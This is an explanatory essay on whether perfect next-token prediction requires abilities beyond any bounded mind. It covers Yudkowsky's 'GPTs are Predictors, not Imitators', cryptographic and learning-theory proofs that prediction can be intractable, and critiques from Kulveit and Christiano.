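# Does perfect next-token prediction demand abilities no bounded mind could have?

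## The argument from perfect text prediction

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Some text makes this very hard. Suppose a web page prints a cryptographic hash, a string of 64 characters computed from a password, and then the password itself, 20 random characters. Anyone with a laptop can make such a page in a second by choosing the password, computing the hash and printing the hash first. But predicting the password from the hash alone is a problem that cryptographers designed to be infeasible.

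Pairs of this kind appear in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, posted to the forum LessWrong in April 2023. "GPT" is OpenAI's name for its series of language models. Yudkowsky was answering the intuitive argument that a system learning to imitate human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He replied that the training task is prediction, not imitation, and that doing it perfectly would take abilities no writer has. Critics object that no real system predicts perfectly, and that training can reward only the best predictions a limited system can make. Judging between these positions takes some information theory and a little cryptography.

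### Loss, entropy and one-way functions

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) explains to students that older language models estimated the next token from counts of which words follow which, whereas large language models learn by guessing. After each guess, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if the probability was 1/8, and zero if it was 1. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by a small step in the direction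 that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens.

The logarithmic penalty favours honest probabilities. Take a source that prints "yes" three times in four and "no" otherwise, at random. A predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 75% averages 0.81 bits per token. One that hedges at 50% averages 1 bit, and one that is overconfident at 95% averages 1.14 bits. However clever the predictor, it cannot average less than 0.81, because nothing in the earlier text bears on the next draw. That floor is the entropy of the source: the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the source. For every predictor,

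average loss = entropy + surplus,

where the surplus (information theorists call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match the true ones. Perfect prediction therefore means giving the true probabilities in light of the text so far. It does not mean knowing every word in advance.

Next-token probabilities multiply up to the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule, which for two tokens reads

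P(first, second) = P(first) × P(second | first),

with the bar meaning "given". Suppose a source picks one of four words at random and prints a code number for the word, then the word itself, each word having its own number. The code has probability 1/4. The word, given the code, has probability 1. A perfect predictor incurs 2 bits on the code and nothing on the word. If the source printed the word first, the 2 bits would fall on the word and the code would cost nothing, so the total comes to 2 bits in either order. Now take a predictor that can work out the code from the word but not the word from the code. It still incurs only 2 bits when the word comes first. When the code comes first it incurs 4, because it has to guess the word afresh.

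With four words any predictor could memorise the table, but no predictor could memorise the table for a cryptographic hash function. Such a function quickly computes a fixed-length string from a text of any length, and is designed to make finding the text from the string infeasible. It is a candidate one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most computer scientists believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Multiplication of large primes is another candidate. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes instantly, but no published method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

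A commenter on the essay pointed out that the hash example works only if the hidden text is hard to guess. If somebody hashes the word "password", an attacker can hash a list of common passwords and look for a match. But twenty random characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones on a keyboard, can be combined in about 2¹³¹ ways, too many for any computer to try.

### Yudkowsky's examples

The essay begins with a thought experiment in which you are in a box, predicting the next token for all the text on the internet. The question is whether this task requires at most human intelligence, or at most the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

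Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet is a list whose every entry gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor has to factor, because the product comes first. Yudkowsky grants that GPT "obviously isn't going to predict that successfully for significantly-sized primes", and says he offers the case to illustrate the principle that a predictor may need more intelligence than whatever produced the text. This concession matters for what the essay can show, because it separates the abilities a perfect score would demand from those he expected GPT to have.

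He makes the same point with pairs of a hash and its plaintext (the text that was hashed), which he uses to contrast two ways of training. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN could produce convincing pairs without inverting a hash, even if its discriminator could compute hashes, because it could make up a plaintext, hash it, and output the hash first. A language model's training loss depends instead on the probability it gave to the actual plaintext in the training data, so being able to produce some other valid pair doesn't help. Predicting that particular plaintext is enormously harder than generating a realistic pair. One commenter added that a model trained on such text and then left to write freely would print a random-looking string in place of the hash, followed by an unrelated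 text, although a program that chose the text first could easily have produced a matching pair.

Other examples involve no cryptography. Much of the internet records what happened in the world, as in the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about the events of a certain day. The writer could look or ask before writing down the answer, but the predictor has to say in advance what it will be, and in some cases perhaps no human would be smart enough to do so. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a later page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, gives a medical example. A report describes a patient who becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day, and it breaks off just before stating whether the ammonia in the blood was "elevated" or "normal". The doctor could copy the laboratory value, but a predictor must infer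 the ammonia level from the symptoms.

Yudkowsky's essay cites Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, as saying that a system that learns to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever made the same point at length in interviews in March 2023. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he told the company's chief executive that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

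The essay does not discuss an important difference between the hash and the recorded-world cases. A hash, together with knowledge of how passwords are made, determines the plaintext almost completely, so the reader lacks only the computation needed to recover it. Tomorrow's news can't be derived from today's text with any amount of computation. Even a perfect predictor would give an election result a probability such as 60% and incur the resulting loss. A passage can therefore be hard to predict because extracting the answer takes too much computation or because the text doesn't contain the answer, and a more capable predictor would gain much only in the first case. Results sections and medical reports mix the two, since part of the outcome follows from things already known and part is chance.

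The next case is human error. People make mistakes when they talk, and a model trained on what they say must predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares a person who makes a mistake with an outside mind that knows the person well enough to foresee it. If that mind played the person on stage, it would make the same mistakes, and nobody should conclude that the actress is so error-prone. Likewise, human mistakes in a model's output show little about the limits of the system that produced them. Here the essay comes closest to the imitation argument that Yudkowsky means to rebut.

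Yudkowsky's next argument is about time. People write much of their text over hours or days, drafting and deleting as they go. A language model computes its probabilities for each token by passing the preceding text through a fixed number of layers in sequence. For GPT-4, Yudkowsky guesses "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". A person can spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle, but the model in training has one pass for each token, and the loss doesn't depend on how long the writer took. Unlike the prime factors example, this argument concerns a bounded machine. The short, fixed computation makes the task harder, but it also makes some of the task's demands impossible to meet.

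Yudkowsky's perhaps simplest example uses made-up words. Somebody asks you for random words and you answer, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Imagine a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps also read everything you ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its penalty on that word would be 2.3 bits. A predictor that could only assume you were picking evenly among 100,000 invented words would incur 16.6 bits. Yudkowsky does not claim that GPTs have reached this level yet. He argues that anything you say counts as human speech because a human said it, whereas the predictor has to infer the thoughts that led you to that word.

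He also uses the example to argue against the view that language models rely mainly on a general ability to simulate people, with a lesser component selecting the person to simulate. He suggests that working out from a few words exactly who is speaking is much harder than saying "mongo" once you are that person. Similarly, a human who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not combine a general talent for behaving like handaxes with an easy way of finding out which handaxe to be. Yudkowsky presents this as a guess about how a very strong predictor would work internally.

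The essay concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human, which it calls a "naked mathematical truth". It also concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their task differs from being a human.

### Three predictors

Most of the disagreement over the essay comes from the word "predictor", which can refer to three different things.

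The ideal predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities, however much computation that takes, and its average loss equals the entropy of the source. On the page with the hash and the password, each of the hash's 64 characters can take 16 values, so the hash could in principle carry 256 bits. But there are only about 2¹³¹ possible passwords, so nearly all conceivable hashes never occur. After about 35 characters, usually only one password would fit what is already on the page, and the ideal predictor could work out both the rest of the hash and the password. Its total loss on the page would be about 131 bits. The obvious method would require computing the hash of every possible password before the first character appeared.

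A bounded predictor has limited computation, memory or size. The bounded optimum is the lowest loss any predictor can reach within a particular limit, so a figure for it is meaningless unless the limit is stated. If the hash function is as strong as cryptographers believe, the characters of the hash are effectively random to any predictor of practical size. Such a predictor would incur close to 4 bits of loss on each of the 64 characters, or about 256 bits, and another 131 bits on the password, which it would have to guess without help from the hash. Its total loss would be about 387 bits. The ideal predictor's loss is 256 bits lower, but no feasible predictor could close a noticeable part of that gap.

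The trained model is the predictor that a particular training run in fact produces. It may fall short of the bounded optimum, because the data were too few, or because gradient descent settled on weights that work fairly well and never found better ones of the same size. On fresh text from a given source, on average,

entropy ≤ loss at the bounded optimum ≤ loss of the trained model,

provided that the trained model itself keeps within the stated limit.

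An argument about perfect prediction concerns the left-hand end of this line, whereas the systems that developers build and sell are at the right-hand end.

### Four claims in one argument

Readers of the essay have taken it to say at least four things:

- (a) Predicting a source can be harder than being that source.
- (b) The prediction task does not stop rewarding skill at the human level.
- (c) The prediction task is harder than being a human.
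- (d) Training on the task will produce the abilities that perfection would need.

Claim (a) compares the ideal predictor with whatever wrote the text. The hash pairs establish it if one-way functions exist, and theorems in cryptography and learning theory make it precise. The claim needs the word "can". Yudkowsky also writes that "in general" it takes more intelligence to predict a particular thing than to generate a realistic one, which is too broad. Predicting a fair die is as easy as rolling it, because the ideal predictor only has to give each face a probability of 1/6. Similarly, if a source computes its next-token probabilities from the visible text alone and then draws a token, as a language model does when it writes, an ideal predictor only has to repeat that computation. The extra difficulty arises when the text depends on something it doesn't show, such as a password, a patient's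 condition, or a train of thought, and the predictor has to infer it.

Claim (b), that the task keeps rewarding skill past the human level, is the one that answers the imitation argument. That argument holds that AIs have no use for abilities beyond human ones if all they do is learn to imitate humans, and Yudkowsky said in the comments under the essay that it was his target. On a weak reading, (b) requires only that human predictors score worse than the entropy, so that some better prediction exists, and the hash example shows this. But a reward that no physical system could obtain has no effect on what a model learns. For (b) to matter in practice, the bounded optimum must lie below the human score under limits that developers can afford.

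If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* later gave a better example for that purpose. It imagines an AI trained on texts up to the year 1601, which has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. Brahe never discovered the laws of planetary motion, but a model that could predict when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky would have a lower loss, and gradient descent would strengthen whatever in the model made that prediction. This example avoids the problem with hashes, because Johannes Kepler worked out the elliptical orbits from Brahe's records with pen and paper. The loss therefore rewards a skill that exceeds Brahe's own but that a bounded mind can have. The newsletter AGI Friday, in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, makes a similar argument from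 doctors' case histories. It finds no clear ceiling on how smart language models could get, but does not infer that they are smarter than people.

The phrase "harder than being a human", in claim (c), has drawn the most objections. The problem is the comparison, because how hard a task is depends on how well it must be done. When a critic pressed him, Yudkowsky explained that he meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. On that reading the standard is the ideal predictor's, or something near it, and the claim is true, since no human can factor the products on the list or give good probabilities for every kind of text on the internet. But the claim is weaker than it sounds. Being a human is not enough to memorise a random number of 50,000 digits either, as the critic observed, and a telephone does that easily. A system is not above humans just because its task includes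 things no human can do. The claim also leaves open whether performing the task as well as some actual model does is harder than being a human.

Claim (d) is about the trained model, and readers dispute whether the essay makes it. One commenter took the essay to argue that a perfect predictor would be enormously powerful and that continued training would produce one. Another denied that Yudkowsky had said this, and read him as rebutting people who held that GPTs could never surpass humans because they merely imitate. The text supports the second reader. The concession about large primes contradicts the strongest form of (d), and the page with the Mars example treats it as "a separate question" whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough for AIs to exceed their teachers. The companion page *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, also from If Anyone Builds It,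 likewise makes only a conditional claim, that if an AI can predict a physics professor's novel answer to a student the first time it appears, then it can reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Whether any training run produces such an AI is an empirical question.

Sutskever went further towards (d) than Yudkowsky did. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a March 2023 interview, he disputed Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Predicting the next token well, he argued, means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote. He said a network that had learned this much from ordinary people could then estimate what a person of far greater insight would do, though no such person exists, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". His argument is a forecast about trained models.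 It depends on how a good but imperfect predictor extrapolates when asked about a writer unlike any in its data, and it doesn't require hashes or perfect prediction.

The scope of (d) is limited to the first stage of training. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned from prediction alone, while developers now go on to train their models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that succeed at a task. Some abilities of current chatbots may therefore not come from text prediction at all. Nor does (d) establish what happens inside the model, since the training task does not determine that. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, yet not every human thought is about survival or reproduction, and that a network shaped by prediction may likewise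 do ordinary arithmetic when given a sum. His argument removes one reason to think that predictors must be shallow, but it gives no reason to think that they will be deep enough to solve any particular problem.

For a trained model to share an ability with the ideal predictor, the ability has to pass two tests. It has to fit within the limits of a real system, so that the bounded optimum has it too, and gradient descent has to produce it from the available data. Inverting a strong hash fails the first test. Predicting the motion of Mars passes the first test, but we don't know whether a network trained on Brahe's journal would learn Kepler's ellipses or a cruder rule that happens to fit, and we won't know until someone trains one.

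## Proofs that perfect next-token prediction can be intractable

Yudkowsky offered his list of primes and his hashed passwords as examples of text that is harder to predict than to write, but he didn't prove that they are. Theorems from cryptography and learning theory prove that such text exists, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. In complexity theory, a program is usually called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Searching through all strings of n bits is not efficient, because it takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows every such power. In these terms, claim (a), that predicting a source can be harder than being that source, means that an efficient program can write certain texts that no efficient program can predict token by token.

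### Documents that contain a factorisation

The shortest proof is in an appendix to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025), whose main theorem is about what next-token prediction can achieve. The proof uses documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂." The two primes are random, with n/4 digits each and the smaller one first. Each character is a token, and spaces pad the document to n characters. A program can easily write such documents by drawing random numbers of the right length, testing each for primality until it has two primes, and multiplying them. The search is short because primality tests are fast and primes are common enough (about one in 690 among numbers near 10³⁰⁰).

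For the other half of the argument, Cao and Vempala assume that factoring is hard on average, meaning that any efficient algorithm finds the factors of a random product at most 1% of the time once the primes are long enough. Suppose that an efficient next-token predictor matched these documents well. Somebody who wanted to factor a number m could give it the prompt "The prime factors of m are" and sample the rest from its probabilities, token by token. They could check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and sample again if it was wrong. This procedure would be an efficient factoring algorithm of the kind that the assumption rules out.

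Cao and Vempala conclude that, for long enough documents, the statistical distance between the real documents and those generated by any efficient next-token predictor is at least 0.99. Statistical distance runs from 0, for two sources that produce every text equally often, to 1, for two sources that have no text in common. With unlimited computation, predicting token by token is equivalent to producing whole documents, because the chain rule converts one into the other. Cao and Vempala's example shows that this equivalence fails when computation is limited.

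The extra loss falls on the smaller prime. An ideal predictor has no loss on either factor, because the product determines both. A predictor that can't factor has to guess the smaller prime, which adds nearly 1,000 bits of loss if the primes have 300 digits. It can then find the larger prime by division, with no further loss.

### A perfect compressor that gives no predictor

The factoring proof assumes that one problem is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve that problem. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) assume only that some one-way function exists, and they state their result in bits of loss. They start from the idea that predicting text and compressing it are the same skill. One direction is well established, because a standard method called arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a compressor that stores each text in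 at most 2 bits more than the predictor's loss on it. Mazor and colleagues show that a good compressor can't always be turned into a good predictor, using a counterexample that closely resembles the page with the hash and the password.

The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a function g that stretches a random string of n bits, the seed, into a string of 2n bits. The outputs of g cannot be truly random, since there are only 2ⁿ seeds but 2²ⁿ strings of 2n bits. But every efficient test returns "yes" on the outputs of g almost exactly as often as on truly random strings, and the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. Cryptographers know how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

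The source picks a seed x at random and prints (g(x), x), the generator's output followed by the seed, 3n bits in all. Its entropy is n bits, because the seed determines everything else. A compressor can reach that figure exactly by keeping the last n bits and throwing the rest away, and the decompressor runs g to restore them. Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, then for any fixed ε above zero and all sufficiently large n, every efficient next-token predictor has

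surplus ≥ (1 − ε) × n bits.

An ideal predictor therefore averages one third of a bit of loss per bit of text, while no efficient one can get noticeably below two thirds. Guessing every bit at even odds gives a loss of one bit. The theorem covers predictors that use precomputed information, such as trained weights, as long as the amount of it grows no faster than a power of n. It holds however long the weights took to compute.

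The proof uses a good predictor to build a test that tells the generator's output from truly random strings. If n = 1,000 and a predictor's total surplus is less than 900 bits, its surplus on the first 2,000 bits, g(x), is also less than 900. Those bits have an entropy of at most 1,000, so the predictor's average loss on them is below 1,900 bits. On truly random strings of 2,000 bits, every predictor's average loss is at least 2,000 bits. The test runs the predictor over a string, adds up the losses, and answers "generated" if the total is 1,994 bits or less.

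At most one random string in 64, or about 1.6%, can pass this test. The predictor's probabilities for all 2²⁰⁰⁰ strings add up to 1, and a string with a loss of 1,994 bits or less has at least 2⁶, or 64, times the average probability. But at least 4.7% of the generator's outputs must pass, because if more than 95.3% had a loss above 1,994 bits, their average loss would exceed 1,900 bits. A gap between 1.6% and 4.7% that persisted as n grew would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The argument works for any fraction of n below 1 in place of 0.9, with the threshold adjusted.

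All of the surplus in this proof comes from the generator's output, which is printed before the seed. An ideal predictor would work out the seed about halfway through g(x) and then predict the remaining bits, just as it could identify the password after about 35 characters of the hash. Printing the seed first would remove the difficulty, as printing the word before its code did for the four-word source.

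Mazor and colleagues also explain why the compressor does not help with predicting the next token. Anyone can feed random bits into a decompressor and get texts with roughly the right frequencies. But next-token prediction requires estimating what share of those bit strings would produce texts that begin in a particular way. If the compressor preserves alphabetical order, the relevant bit strings form an unbroken run, like the words beginning with "pre" in a dictionary, and two quick searches find where the run starts and ends. Mazor and colleagues prove that this method turns every order-preserving compressor into an equally good next-token predictor. The compressor that keeps only the seed does not preserve order, so the seeds whose outputs begin with 0110, for example, are scattered among all 2ⁿ. The theorem implies that nobody can efficiently estimate such shares for one prefix after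 another accurately enough to predict the text.

### If one-way functions do not exist

Mazor and colleagues derive a converse to the theorem from 1989 work by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. If no one-way functions exist, not even ones that are hard to invert only at certain input lengths, then every source that an efficient program can generate has an efficient next-token predictor that is almost perfect. For any constant c > 0, some efficient predictor generates texts whose statistical distance from the real ones is below 1/n^c.

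A program generates the text from random choices, and the predictor sees only the first part of that text. If every efficient function is easy to invert, the predictor can find random choices that would have produced what it has seen, rerun the program with them, and look at what comes next. An arbitrary inverter might keep returning the same unrepresentative choices. Impagliazzo and Luby therefore applied the inverter to a slightly larger function, which also outputs part of a random hash of the choices, so that the predictor can estimate how many choices lead to each continuation.

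The guarantee concerns statistical distance, so a predictor that satisfies it could still incur a large loss on a few rare texts. Even so, the two results together link this version of claim (a) to the foundations of cryptography. If predicting were about as easy as writing for every efficient source, nobody could build a secure hash function or a pseudorandom generator.

### Writing a text and computing its probability

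Yudkowsky's contrast between producing a convincing sample and predicting the actual text also has an older formal counterpart. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes a generator, which turns random bits into texts with the right frequencies, from an evaluator, which takes a finished text and returns its probability. A next-token predictor can do both, since drawing one token after another generates a text, and multiplying the next-token probabilities of a finished text gives its probability. So if a distribution has no efficient evaluator, no efficient program can give its exact next-token probabilities.

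Kearns and colleagues found that perfect prediction can be intractable even for a very simple source. The source tosses coins and prints bits. Each bit depends on at most three coins and is 1 if any of them came up heads, and one coin may affect many bits. A few lines of code can generate these texts, but computing the probability of a particular text can involve a hard counting problem: given a group of people and a list of pairs from the group, how many possible committees include at least one member of every listed pair?

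To encode this problem, the source tosses one coin for each person and one for each possible pair. It then prints two bits for every pair. One records the pair's coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the other is 1 if that coin or either person's coin came up heads. In one possible text, the recorded coin is 0 for every listed pair and 1 for every other pair, and all the remaining bits are 1. For a listed pair, the remaining bit can be 1 only if at least one of the two people's coins came up heads. An unlisted pair imposes no condition, since its own coin came up heads. The people whose coins came up heads therefore form a committee of the required kind. The probability of the text is the share of all possible committees that qualify, halved once for every possible pair in the group. Computing this probability would therefore give the number of qualifying committees, and complexity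 theorists have shown that counting them is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

Reversing (g(x), x) makes it easy to predict, but exact prediction of the coin source is intractable in any order, because the chain rule holds for every order. However, this theorem is about exact probabilities, and the texts that encode hard counts may almost never occur, so a predictor could get them wrong without noticeably affecting its average loss. The theorem of Mazor and colleagues is about average loss.

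Kearns and colleagues also proved that an efficient learner can reconstruct exactly which coins feed which bits from samples of the coin source. It can then generate texts with exactly the right frequencies, although nobody can efficiently compute those frequencies. Another of their sources shows the same contrast. It has a fixed number N, the product of two secret primes, and prints numbers that are squares modulo N a certain fraction of the time and non-squares otherwise. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can tell the two apart without the primes. But multiplying a printed number by a random square gives a fresh number of the same kind. A learner can therefore store samples and multiply them by random squares, which produces squares at nearly the right rate even though the learner can't identify them.

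The same paper also addresses what training can find. Suppose a source prints n − 1 random bits, then a final bit that records whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd, with an error 10% of the time. A predictor with those positions built in only has to keep a running tally, and its average loss on the final bit is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Yet if a standard conjecture about learning from such noisy data holds at that error rate, no efficient learner can get close to 0.47 bits from samples, however it represents what it has learned. The best bounded predictor therefore matches the ideal one here, but the trained model falls short of both. Kearns and colleagues prove a stronger result for sources that apply a secret function to a random string and print both the string and the output. The function comes from a family that no efficient test can distinguish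 from random functions. If one-way functions exist, an efficient learner cannot even learn to generate such texts, although a small program containing the secret can generate and predict them perfectly.

### When the finished text is easy to check

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes sources of text for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator, but generating the texts is harder. Such an evaluator can work only on finished texts, because one that also worked on partial texts could efficiently predict each next token and so generate the texts.

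In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) examined how much harder it can be to predict a text's next symbol than to check the whole text. (Autoregressive models work token by token.) Each of their texts consists of a logical formula followed by a proposed solution, for example "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" followed by 1101, which makes A, B and D true and C false. The probability of a text depends only on its length if the solution works, and is zero if it doesn't. Checking the solution is quick, so a small program can compute the probability of any finished text, up to a constant factor.

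Predicting the first digit after the formula is much harder. From any formula F, we can build a second formula that adds one new variable, placed first, and is true exactly when either all the variables are false or the new variable is true and F holds. This second formula always has a solution, so texts that start with it do occur. But the digit after it can be 1 exactly when F has a solution. Anyone who could tell whether the probability of a 1 is zero could therefore tell whether F can be satisfied. This is the satisfiability problem, which is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient program solves it.

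Lin and colleagues assume a little more, that even a store of precomputed hints would not help unless its size grew faster than every power of the formula's length. A model's weights are such a store, so no amount of training data or training time could remove the obstacle. They prove that efficient predictors cannot reproduce the exact probabilities, or even give a positive probability to all and only the correct texts. In a similar source, every probability is positive, and efficient predictors still cannot approximate the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor. As with the coin source, these are worst-case results, meaning that every efficient predictor must fail on some formulas, but those formulas might be rare. Such results need only a weaker assumption, which could be true even if one-way functions did not exist.

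The texts (g(x), x) are easy to write, and easy to check by running g on the last n bits. They are still hard to predict, because a next-token predictor has to give probabilities for unfinished texts, before it has seen all the bits needed for the check.

### Incomputable, intractable, or too long for one pass

All of these results concern predictions that a computer could make with enough time. There are also predictions that no computer could ever make, and predictions that a particular kind of network has too few steps to make.

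Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed the best-known incomputable predictor in the 1960s, for use when nothing is known about the source. It considers every program that could have printed the text so far and weights each by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. The probability of a symbol coming next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print it next. If a program of K bits computes the true probabilities of the source, the predictor's total surplus is at most about K bits, however long the text becomes. No computer can calculate the predictor's probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate the probabilities by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but no general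 procedure can determine how close the approximation is.

This incomputability comes from requiring one predictor to work for every computable source. If the program that writes the text is known and always stops within a fixed number of steps, trying all its random choices gives the exact next-token probabilities. For the page with the hash and the password, the prediction is computable in principle but intractable, because a machine that tried a billion billion passwords a second would need more than 100 trillion years.

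Other predictions take a laptop only a second but may still require too many sequential steps for a language model. For example, a page might print a short random text, followed by the result of hashing it a million times, each time hashing the previous result. Anyone can get the answer by carrying out the million steps in order, but nobody knows a shortcut. A network with a hundred layers performs only a few hundred operations in sequence for each token. Lin and colleagues remark that most architectures do a bounded or linear amount of work per symbol, and suspect that this is sometimes too little, but their theorems are about much looser limits. They also describe relaxing the constraint by letting the model write intermediate symbols before the next visible one. A model that could write out the successive hashes could carry out all million steps. Developers can therefore change the limit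 on a single pass by building or using the model differently, whereas no change of architecture would make a strong hash easy to invert.

### Where the proofs stop

Every theorem here depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. This assumption implies that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method of finding them. Mathematicians have been trying to prove that P ≠ NP since the 1970s. Few doubt it, and much of internet security relies on the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist.

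The theorems also describe what happens as texts get longer, without giving the length at which prediction becomes infeasible. Cao and Vempala introduce their example with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A laptop can factor this eleven-digit number almost instantly by trying the roughly 20,000 primes up to its square root. Cao and Vempala state only that a predictor fails once the numbers pass a threshold that depends on the predictor. Estimates of how hard it is to break a 256-bit hash or factor a 600-digit product come from cryptographers' experience of trying.

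For texts of any fixed length, a large enough table can replace computation. Lin and colleagues point out that a model whose parameters grow exponentially with the length of the text could store the right probabilities for every possible beginning and look them up in the time it takes to read the text. Memorising a short list takes far less space. If a web page in the training data listed a thousand products of 300-digit primes, each followed by its factors, a network could memorise the smaller prime for every entry in about 125 kilobytes. It would then predict the factors on that page perfectly without being able to factor anything. Memorisation works even for incomputable problems. No program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but a model could memorise the answers for a list of a hundred. The lower bounds of Mazor and colleagues therefore apply to fresh texts from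 the source, each with a new seed, and not to a file the model has already seen.

The theorems are about how much computation prediction takes, which isn't quite what Yudkowsky meant by intelligence. Trying every seed of a generator requires no insight, though it would take impossibly long. The proofs show that a predictor may need vastly more computing power than the program that generated the text, but not that it would need to understand anything the program's author didn't.

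The proofs also don't establish how much human-written text has this form. Lin and colleagues could not say whether most sets of easily checked texts are hard to predict, and noted that the question seems close to open problems about how hard such puzzles are on average. Hashes paired with their plaintexts are probably uncommon on the internet. If one page in a million contained a fresh pair with a surplus of 256 bits, and pages averaged 1,000 tokens, the pairs would add about a quarter of a millionth of a bit per token to the loss of every feasible predictor.

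## The reply that real predictors are bounded

A predictor could ignore every hashed password on the internet with almost no effect on its overall performance. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this point in a long comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on 9 April 2023, the day after the essay appeared. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a system learning to predict internet text need not stop at human-level intelligence. But he thought parts of the reasoning were confused or wrong, above all the "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. He wrote that people and GPTs both have a limited amount of computation to divide among many predictions, which he called a problem of cognitive economy.

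### Brains predict as well

According to a well-known theory in neuroscience, part of what a brain does is predict what the senses will deliver next. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a close but not exact counterpart to next-token training, since the brain keeps adjusting the connections between its neurons towards whatever would have best predicted the latest input. Kulveit's own research starts from a related theory, "active inference", in which organisms also reduce their prediction errors by changing the world around them. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit 2023) treats language models as atypical cases of active inference.

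The brain's prediction task has no upper limit on difficulty either. A friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the Large Hadron Collider data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson. What the friend saw on a screen depended on a vast number of particle collisions, the complicated detectors that recorded them and the computers that processed the data, so predicting it required modelling all of these. Perfectly predicting what one person sees would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Kulveit thought perfect text prediction would require about the same understanding, which would make the two tasks about equally hard at the limit.

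Yudkowsky answered that he had compared GPT's task with being an actual human, and had not compared the two tasks at the limit. He meant that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. In a second answer he agreed that it would be "just false" to call text prediction harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both were done perfectly. So no one in the exchange defended the most ambitious reading of claim (c), that the prediction task is harder than being a human.

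### Difficulty depends on the pass mark

Kulveit was not satisfied with the more modest reading. He called the comparison a type error, a programmer's term for combining things of different kinds, such as adding a number to a name. "Predict the next word on the internet" is a task, while "being an actual human" is a level of performance at many tasks. How difficult a task is depends on how well it must be done.

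Kulveit then tried filling in the missing standard. Predicting the signals in your retina well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but he found this comparison uninformative because no system does the second. When he set the standard for text at GPT-4's actual performance instead, he could not rank the two tasks by difficulty, since humans and GPT-4 can each do their own task but would fail at the other's.

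Kulveit attributed much of the human failure to the breadth of the task. GPT-4 models the writing of all of humanity, a task poorly suited to a single mind. A person would likewise do worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to each of a hundred million customers, but probably better for one customer they had studied in detail. Kulveit expected that humanity as a whole would comfortably beat GPT-4 if every person on earth read everything one other person had written and then predicted that person's text.

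Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had raised a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky also posted the essay. He agreed that GPTs were best thought of as predictors and would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he thought reaching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than doing the human task as well as humans do. A commenter, antimonyanthony, asked why the difficulty of a task should stop mattering just because training ends well short of perfection.

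Christiano replied with a variant of rock paper scissors. You see your opponent's move before you choose your own, but it is encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring. The encryption has to include some randomness, or you could encrypt all three moves yourself and see which one matched. Playing perfectly means breaking the cipher, and in that sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins 33% of the time after training has learned nothing difficult, because anyone can win a third of the rounds by choosing at random.

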